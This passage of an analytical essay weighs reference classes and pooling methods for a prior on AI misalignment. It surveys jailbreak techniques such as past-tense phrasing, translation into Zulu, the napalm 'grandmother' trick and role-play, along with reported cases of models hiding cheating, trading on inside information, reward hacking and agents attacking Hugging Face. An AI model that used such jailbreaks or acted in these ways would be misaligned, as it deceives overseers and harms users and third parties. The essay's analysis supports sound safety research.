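The example is persuasive because we know a lot about coworkers, and almost none of them poison people. But that is a base rate from the human class, and the two sides disagree about whether it applies to AI systems. The coworker also wasn't trained with rewards for looking generous, as an AI system might be.

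A view can be falsifiable without making detailed predictions. *IABIED Book Review* compares the pessimists to someone who has no idea which lottery number will win but is sure that his own won't. Such confidence is reasonable if safe goals are a tiny share of the goals that training might produce. But both this analogy and the counting argument depend on training picking goals at random, and the behaviour of language models is some evidence that it doesn't.

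The charge applies more strongly to how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence. They say we learn little from ordinary good behaviour, yet they cite six kinds of bad behaviour as just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. The six include a model that apologised for cheating on code and then cheated in places that were harder to spot, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions while able to explain why this was harmful. These two positions can be consistent. If training rewards a pleasant manner, both a kind system and an alien one will be pleasant in familiar situations, and only unusual situations will distinguish them. But then steadily better conduct in unusual situations would have to count against the theory.

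Barnett and his colleagues also think the six cases fit a theory of human drives better, since people flatter, cheat and hold hateful views too. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) similarly connects reports of deception and blackmail with patterns of interaction that models learn from people. This reading works well for those cases but is less convincing for other examples in the supplement, such as models whose conversations with each other turn into gibberish, or one that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them.

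The sharp line between before and after is also questionable. Barnett and his colleagues observe that Microsoft could resist attempts to shut it down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where people can still notice faults and fix them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp break, though he doesn't think this proves the sceptics right.

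Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* mocks the plan of fixing faults as they appear. In it, a captive admits to an unwelcome thought, and his captor beats him with a club and concludes that the thought is gone. Correction should work if AI faults are like random errors in aircraft, but if they come from something the system wants, punishment may only teach it to hide them. In that case, a long middle period helps only if developers can tell whether a fault is gone or hidden.

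### When direct evidence should replace the classes

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that forecasters should drop the broad classes now, because even poor evidence about modern AI is far better than the comparison with evolution. Forecasters would likewise drop statistics on past wars once reports arrived from the front.

This is right for an agent that closely resembles existing ones. A shop choosing a refund agent should look at how similar agents have handled refunds and ignore foxes and contraception. For a much stronger system that nobody has built, existing systems are no longer direct evidence. They are the most recent member of the reference class, and probably the most useful one, but a forecaster still has to ask whether the new system will be built the same way.

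### What jailbreaks show

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In late 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten described an already familiar pattern in which journalists tricked each new chatbot into saying "I love racism" and its maker promised to do better. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) treats the years of jailbreaks since then as a test of the optimistic view.

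On that view, capable models should readily adopt simple human values that appear throughout their training data. "Don't help people do obvious serious harm" ought to be among the easiest, because it is simple, developers reinforce it heavily, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make it hold. Yet people have got models to break it by putting a request in the past tense, translating it into Zulu or embedding it in a data file. A person who understood the rule would see that a recipe for nerve gas is just as harmful in Zulu. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which worked on the prompts used in training.

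Readers of the essay raised two good objections. Some jailbreaks work by deception. For example, a user might claim that his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with a recipe for napalm. A model that falls for this may have decent values but poor judgement. Other jailbreaks get the model to play a different character, so the usual assistant could be well aligned but not be the one responding. The author replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, and that a well-aligned assistant doesn't help much if users can easily replace it.

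People also find jailbreaks by searching for them. If a random trick has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, someone who tries 5,000 independent ones has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about how a model acts when nobody is trying to trick it. The number of attempts a skilled person needs would be more informative, and skilled people have often needed only hours. That is evidence against the claim that good values take hold firmly and without effort, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent left alone would turn against its developers.

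### The case that alignment is already happening

In the opposing essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga thinks that models mostly do what developers intend, and do so better as they become more capable. In one well-known test, a model acting as a trader made an illegal trade on inside information. Agarriga interprets this as obedience, because the model's managers had stressed how much they were counting on it. The rate of misconduct fell almost to zero when the instructions clearly discouraged such trades, and rose almost to 100 per cent when they encouraged them. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a detector of signs of lying in the model's internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent.

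agarriga expects jailbreaks to fade as models get harder to confuse. The evidence the essay cites is mixed. Larger models weren't consistently more robust without safety training, although they learned more efficiently from training against attacks.

Some of the essay's claims can also be checked against later events. It says that each release seems to reduce reward hacking, that nobody has seen a model scheming to take over the world in its written reasoning, and that models aren't yet clever enough to hide such thoughts. The essay predates the incidents of summer 2026, since it calls Anthropic's November 2025 experiment recent. METR later caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any earlier public model it had tested, which counts against the claim about reward hacking. The idea that models misbehave when they misread what people want fits some of AISI's runs, in which nobody had told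 the agents to leave outsiders alone. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, since those agents recognised that what they were doing was wrong. The claim about takeover has held up better, because even those agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

### Observations that both sides could accept

The middle range that Barnett and his colleagues describe offers the best test. Researchers could measure how often agents resist correction when they have a real opportunity. They should include only agents that have done badly in separate tests of concealment, because a pessimist could argue that agents good at concealment were behaving well while they waited for a better opportunity. Barnett and his colleagues should lose confidence if resistance became more common as agents grew more capable, while Yudkowsky and Soares should lose confidence if it stayed rare in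 situations unlike any in training.

Developers could test Byrnes's argument with a different experiment, in which they give copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks and see whether the copies become more ruthless. If a heavily trained copy went well beyond human knowledge and still treated people considerately, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

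For jailbreaks, testers could track how many attempts it takes to break each new model using kinds of trick its developers haven't yet patched. A steep rise in that number would support agarriga's view. The jailbreak essay's author would treat even a complete solution to jailbreaks as only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because success after years of effort isn't the same as success by default. That is reasonable, but optimists could ask how many years of effort would still count as easy.

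Each side should state its probabilities before the results arrive. Suppose a pessimist gives a 70 per cent chance that the rate of resistance will at least double over the next three generations of models, and an optimist gives 20 per cent. A doubling or more would shift the odds towards the pessimist's view by a factor of 3.5, and anything less would shift them towards the optimist's by a factor of about 2.7. Someone who thinks a doubling is equally likely under either view expects to learn nothing from the test about which is right, and should say so before anyone runs it.

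## Combining the classes into one prior

A shop deciding whether an agent may handle refunds alone can't act on a list of reference classes with different rates. Someone has to turn those rates into a probability, or at least a range, by choosing how much weight each class gets and how to combine the rates. The choice of weights alone can change the prior from reassuring to alarming.

In his essay about values, Pope estimated how much of our evidence about the link between a training process and the resulting goals comes from each source. He gave about 60 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution and 36 per cent to everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology and machine-learning results. He said he had not thought deeply about these weights. In a later note he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning and had shifted his weights quite a lot towards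 machine-learning results, but he didn't give new numbers.

These weights reflect how much to rely on each class, not how often things go wrong in it. To use invented rates as an example, suppose the chance that an AI system learns a disposition to act seriously against its developers' wishes is 5 per cent judging by human learning, 95 per cent judging by evolution, and 20 per cent judging by everything else.

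### Averaging the rates

The simplest method multiplies each rate by its weight and adds the results:

P = 0.60 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% + 0.36 × 20% = 14%.

Someone who thinks evolution is the better guide might swap the first two weights. The same rates then give

P = 0.04 × 5% + 0.60 × 95% + 0.36 × 20% = 64%.

The two forecasters agree on what happened in every class, yet one's prior suggests "safe by default" and the other's suggests "dangerous by default". Pope's later note would also change his prior. If he moved 40 points of weight from human learning to machine learning, and machine learning had the 20 per cent rate, his prior would rise from 14 to 20 per cent.

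### Averaging the odds

Another method combines odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The weighted geometric mean of the odds raises each class's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

pooled odds = (1/19)^0.60 × 19^0.04 × (1/4)^0.36 ≈ 0.117.

That is a probability of about 10 per cent. Swapping the first two weights gives pooled odds of about 3.16, or 76 per cent. In this example, changing the pooling method moves the answer by 4 percentage points in one case and 12 in the other, while changing the weights moves it by at least 50. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) also found that the weights seemed to matter much more than the pooling method in data from forecasting sites.

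The methods differ most when one class has an extreme rate. If the rate for human learning were 0.1 per cent instead of 5, the average with Pope's weights would fall only from 14 to 11 per cent, because evolution and the other classes contribute most of it. The geometric mean would fall from 10 to about 1 per cent. If any class with a nonzero weight had a rate of zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other rates.

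Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts by people who have each considered everything they know. It had done better than the simple average in the two large comparisons that he knew of. Unlike the simple average, it also gives the same answer whether a forecaster pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. If new evidence favours safety by three to one, updating the average of 14 per cent gives about 5 per cent, but updating the three rates separately and then averaging them with the old weights gives about 7 per cent. The forecaster can remove this discrepancy by also adjusting the weights, since a class that made the evidence more likely should now count for more.

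*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities instead. It describes someone who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 per cent. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, 5.5 per cent is correct. In 200 such situations, 100 would have a true rate of 1 per cent and 100 a true rate of 10 per cent, so the event would happen about 11 times, or 5.5 per cent of the time.

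Sevilla accepts this exception. He would average the probabilities when they come from models with incompatible assumptions, such as one estimate that assumes advanced AI will grow out of present methods and another that assumes it will come from emulated brains. Likewise, a forecaster who believes that an AI system will turn out either much like a person or much like a product of evolution, but doesn't know which, should average. But going by the checklist of causes, a trained system seems to resemble each class in some respects. Each class then provides partial evidence about the same system, which is closer to the case for pooling odds. Since neither description fits perfectly, a forecaster should report both the averaged probability and the result of pooling odds. Sevilla also warns against trying several methods and keeping the answer one likes best.

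### Counting discounted cases

Both kinds of average ignore how many cases stand behind each rate. Evolution's 95 per cent comes from one species, but it goes into the calculation in the same way as a rate from thousands of independent trials. A forecaster can correct this by adding cases instead of rates. She starts with a Beta distribution with settings a and b, as in the estimates for past inventions, and adds the cases from each class, multiplied by a relevance weight r between zero and one. If class i has n cases, k of them bad, her estimate is

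(a + Σ rᵢkᵢ) / (a + b + Σ rᵢnᵢ).

The counts in the table are invented, but they roughly match the earlier rates. They give evolution as much weight as possible by counting the human species as a definite failure and as fully relevant.

| Class | Independent cases | Bad cases | Relevance | Discounted cases | Discounted bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human learning | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
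| Everything else | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Evolution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a and b are both 1, the estimate without evolution is 3.5/22, or 16 per cent. With evolution it is 4.5/23, or 20 per cent. Evolution is only one case, and it would have to count as 15 fully relevant cases to bring the estimate to 50 per cent.

People who rely on human evolution therefore need to argue from mechanism, because its frequency can't support a high prior. They could argue that the causes of decent behaviour in people, such as inborn social drives, are missing from AI systems. If that made human learning irrelevant, the estimate would rise to 4/13, or 31 per cent. They could also claim that a general mechanism leads strongly selected minds to pursue something other than what their makers wanted. Let m be the probability that this mechanism applies to the system, q the chance of a dangerous disposition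 if it does, and p the estimate from counting cases. Then

P = mq + (1 − m)p.

If q is 90 per cent and p is 20 per cent, the prior is 55 per cent when m is one half and 27 per cent when m is one tenth. Nearly all the disagreement is now about m, and settling it requires knowing how training works.

One problem with counting cases is that nobody knows how to choose between a relevance of 0.1 and 0.2. Large classes can also badly distort the estimate. If a forecaster entered all eight billion living people at a relevance of one in a million, she would still add 8,000 cases, and evidence from other classes could not move her estimate much. These people are not independent cases, because if the comparison with people is mistaken, it is mistaken for all of them. She should therefore discount first for dependence between cases, as with copies of one AI agent, and only then for relevance.

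The method has the advantage of showing how uncertain the rate is. In the example, the 90 per cent range runs from about 8 to 34 per cent. Even this range is too narrow, because the method treats the relevance weights as known.

### Freitas-Groff's pooled estimates

In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried pooling with real data. He collected dozens of estimates for two outcomes of superhuman AI: human extinction, and the share of resources otherwise available to people that AI would control. He calculated a risk over ten years, over fifty years and per event. He shortened the timescales for some biological classes because an AI might act much faster than a species does.

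He weighted estimates equally by default, but gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another and occasionally gave more to a class that seemed especially apt. He gave the most weight to what happened when a much more intelligent species appeared, less to other threats of human extinction, and far less to the remaining classes. These are his results for extinction within fifty years.

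| Class | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 6.69% | 0.52% | 67% |
| Past technologies | 3.94% | 2.78% | 6.33% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.065% | 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | 0.072% | 0.139% | 0.104% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | 0.056% |
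| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% | |

The row on species shows how much an estimate can depend on the boundary of a class. About half of very large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, so the rate for the class "humans" is 50 per cent. But the other great apes seem not to have driven anything to extinction, so Freitas-Groff also divided that figure by eight, the number of great ape species, which gives 6.25 per cent. Dividing by 450 for all primates gives 0.11 per cent. He included all three estimates, along with others based on invasive mammals. A critic could say that only humans have the kind of intelligence that matters, and Freitas-Groff accepts that this might make the threat from AI larger than the pooled figure suggests.

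His data on AI systems came from a database of incidents that included very few deaths. To estimate the chance of an incident that killed eight billion people, he fitted several standard curves to these deaths and extended them. Normal curves gave zero. Pareto curves, which make very large events much less rare, gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he says these extrapolations deserve great scepticism.

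The zeros also created a problem for pooling, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaced each estimate of 0 or 100 per cent with the next most extreme estimate, a technique called winsorising. For example, if three equally weighted estimates are 0, 0.1 and 1 per cent, winsorising changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 1 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.22 per cent. If the middle estimate were 0.0001 per cent, the result would be about 0.002 per cent. The smallest estimate above zero can have a large effect on the result because it also replaces the zero.

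Freitas-Groff concluded that the prior for human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are used. The two pooled figures in the table come from the same estimates but differ by a factor of more than 100. The pooling method matters far more here than in the example with Pope's weights because these rates differ by many powers of ten. When a reader asked about such a case, Sevilla leaned towards the average, though he would still report both figures. He reasoned that a few high estimates account for most of the concern and that the priority is to find out whether they can be ruled out.

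For control of resources, the prior ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, and the pooled estimates were about 16 and 26 per cent. The fifty-year averages were 6 per cent for newly capable species, 14 per cent for major inventions that transformed the world, 20 per cent for governments and companies, and 30.5 per cent for AI's forecast share of the economy. The figure for inventions is a probability, and Freitas-Groff admits that using it as a share of resources is a stretch. He was surprised that the priors for AI control were so much higher than those for extinction. History contains many transformations but no human extinction, so a method based on history will tend to produce this gap.

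Some of the published numbers can't be right. The geometric mean for AI systems is higher than its highest input, and the average for AI's share of the economy is below the lowest estimate, 34.3 per cent. The average for species is 6.69 per cent in the summary but 8.24 per cent in the detailed section. Correcting these errors would not close a gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, but they are a good reason not to quote the results to two decimal places.

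The exercise also measures outcomes rather than dispositions. AI could control much of the economy because people told it to, and Freitas-Groff notes that this might increase what humanity can achieve. Suppose the chance of extinction is 4 per cent and only AI with dangerous dispositions could cause it. If such dispositions led to extinction half the time, the chance that AI has them would be 8 per cent. If they did so only one time in ten, because people usually contained the damage, the chance would be 40 per cent. A developer therefore can't use his results to determine whether a trained system is safe or dangerous by default.

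The classes in the exercise rarely support a very high chance of extinction. Only two put it well above even odds, and one of those was recalls of car models for any fault at all. The other was the effect of humans on large animals. In Africa and Eurasia, where those animals had evolved alongside people, between 11 and 26 per cent of them died out. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 per cent did. If the comparison holds for AI, the risk depends a good deal on whether advanced systems arrive gradually or all at once.

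### When the verdict should be "unknown"

Reference classes that disagree can still give a usable prior if people agree on how to weight them. If one class has a rate of 5 per cent and another 95 per cent, and everyone gives the first nine-tenths of the weight, the average is 14 per cent, which most people could accept. But a forecaster who can't find good reasons to prefer Pope's weights to the swapped ones could have a prior of either 14 or 64 per cent. "Unknown" is then the honest verdict, because the range includes both "probably safe" and "probably dangerous".

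Some philosophers and statisticians represent this state of mind with imprecise probabilities. A person holds a set of probabilities instead of a single one, such as every value from 10 to 76 per cent, the lowest and highest results in the worked example. She updates every value in the set when new evidence arrives. Evidence that favours safety by three to one would change this range to about 4 to 51 per cent.

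A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. Suppose that an extra month of testing costs $10,000 and would prevent a loss of $200,000 if the agent is dangerous. The test is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5 per cent, which is true of every value in the range of 10 to 76 per cent. If the test would prevent a loss of only $25,000, it is worthwhile above 40 per cent, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold. The developer then needs more evidence or an additional rule, such as acting on the highest probability in the range.

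The range can also be too wide to be useful. If a person starts with every value from 0 to 100 per cent, ordinary evidence won't narrow the range, because starting values of 0 and 100 don't change and others are close enough to them to stay extreme. To learn from tests, a person has to rule out some values in advance and needs a reason for doing so. Past cases can provide that reason even when they can't justify one exact figure.

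In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case for agnosticism. They think numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe can make speculation look like measurement. They accept that governments may have to act before concrete evidence arrives, because waiting could be too late, but they point out that governments also have to set priorities and don't spend much on defence against alien invasion. This is a good argument against basing a law on somebody's estimate of 14 per cent, but a weaker one against writing the estimate down, because giving a number and the weights behind it lets others see exactly where they disagree. Unreliable estimates are also no better as evidence that a precaution is unnecessary than as evidence that it is needed.

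### Why equal shares for every goal is a strong assumption

People who don't know what to expect sometimes divide the probability equally among the possibilities, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. The answer then depends on how they list the possibilities, and it can change without any new evidence about AI. If the list is "the system has the goal its developers intended" and "it has a different goal", each gets 50 per cent. If the second possibility is split into 99 different goals, the chance of the intended one falls to 1 per cent. A more hopeful person could instead list 99 slightly different ways of being helpful and one way of being harmful, and get 99 per cent for safety.

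The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, only an eighth do. Ignorance gives us no reason to prefer length over volume, so we need some other basis for choosing between them.

The counting argument about AI goals assigns equal probability to each possible goal, but it could just as well assign equal probability to each setting of a network's weights. Suppose 900 settings produce an honest system, 100 produce a deceptive one, and all score equally well in training. The chance of deception is 50 per cent if we count the two dispositions and 10 per cent if we count the settings. Real training doesn't pick at random from either list, so being nearly certain that a system will have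 the wrong goal means making a claim about how training works. That claim may be true, but it needs evidence, and so does a prior of one half.

### Why "unknown" does not mean "safe"

The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the EA Forum) argues that a risk can deserve concern even when nobody can estimate it. He compares AI with climate change, where scientists have tested models and records of past changes in temperature. For AI, people have loose analogies, arguments that use ambiguous concepts, present systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and the single case of human evolution. He finds it hard to see how anyone could become confident that the risk is fairly small, even if it is.

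Garfinkel suggests that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it something like a 10 per cent chance, and that understanding it much better would have about a 90 per cent chance of making them less worried. These two figures are consistent. For example, a full analysis might have a 90 per cent chance of lowering the estimate to 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 91 per cent, and the weighted average of these results is still 10 per cent. People who can't carry out the analysis should stay at 10 per cent, even though it would probably reassure them.

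This also means the most worrying risks on a list may be there partly because they are hard to study. Garfinkel thinks this could be true of AI, but he doesn't conclude that people are wrong to worry more about AI than about risks they understand.

Because there is so little evidence, people's conclusions depend heavily on their priors. Garfinkel notices that some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. The question makes sense only to someone who starts with a high probability and looks for evidence to lower it. Garfinkel starts with a low probability and expects others to give him reasons to raise it. He adds that it is unclear how anyone should choose a prior here, which helps explain why estimates of the risk vary so much.

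A very low estimate may also be too low because the analysis behind it could be wrong, as Garfinkel illustrates with a quoted passage on errors in risk analysis. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the true chance is 10 per cent. The overall chance is then about 0.5 per cent, roughly 50 times the original estimate. A developer who calls an agent safe because of a clever argument should consider how often such arguments are wrong.

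Not knowing how an AI system will behave isn't evidence that it is dangerous. A forecaster who starts with a wide range and then assumes its highest value in every decision has in practice adopted that value. If that is sensible, the reason is the size of the possible harm rather than the prior.

### Dropping one class at a time

A forecaster can test how much a prior depends on any one class by removing each class in turn, rescaling the remaining weights to total 100 per cent, and recalculating the prior. The table shows the results for the invented rates.

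| Classes used | Pope's weights, average | Pope's weights, odds | Swapped weights, average | Swapped weights, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.0% | 10.5% | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| Without human learning | 27.5% | 27.8% | 66.9% | 78.9% |
| Without evolution | 10.6% | 8.6% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Without everything else | 10.6% | 7.1% | 89.4% | 92.9% |

Removing any one class leaves the prior below 30 per cent under Pope's weights. With the swapped weights, removing evolution lowers it from 64 to 18.5 per cent, so the 64 per cent prior depends on a class with one member. Anyone who accepts that prior should be able to explain why a single species deserves so much weight.

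Removing classes one at a time won't reveal a flaw they all share, such as containing no learner that could overpower its overseers. The result may also look stable just because two classes are really one. Someone who lists "children" and "employees" separately could drop either one, and the other would still support the same conclusion. It therefore makes sense to also try dropping similar classes together.

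### Reporting the result

The following template records what readers need in order to check a prior, with the invented example filled in.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question, unit, conditions and period | Will one system trained with ordinary care have a disposition to act seriously against its developers' wishes at release? |
| Classes used, and classes rejected with reasons | Human learning, evolution, everything else; none rejected |
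| Rate and number of independent cases in each | 5% of 100; one case, rated at 95%; 20% of 50 |
| Weights, and when the forecaster chose them | 60%, 4% and 36%, before looking up the rates |
| Result by each method | 14% by averaging, 10% by odds, 20% by counting cases at the relevance weights given earlier |
| Range under other weights the forecaster considers defensible | 10% to 76% |
| Class that matters most | Evolution, if it has a large weight |
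| Verdict | Unknown |
| What would change it | Evidence that the causes of human decency are present in, or missing from, trained systems |

The verdict depends on the row on the range. A forecaster who thinks the swapped weights are indefensible could use the same rates to reach "safe by default", and should then say which facts about training rule those weights out. When several people contribute estimates, Sevilla suggests also giving the number of forecasts and their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so readers can see whether a middling figure reflects agreement or averages strongly opposed views.
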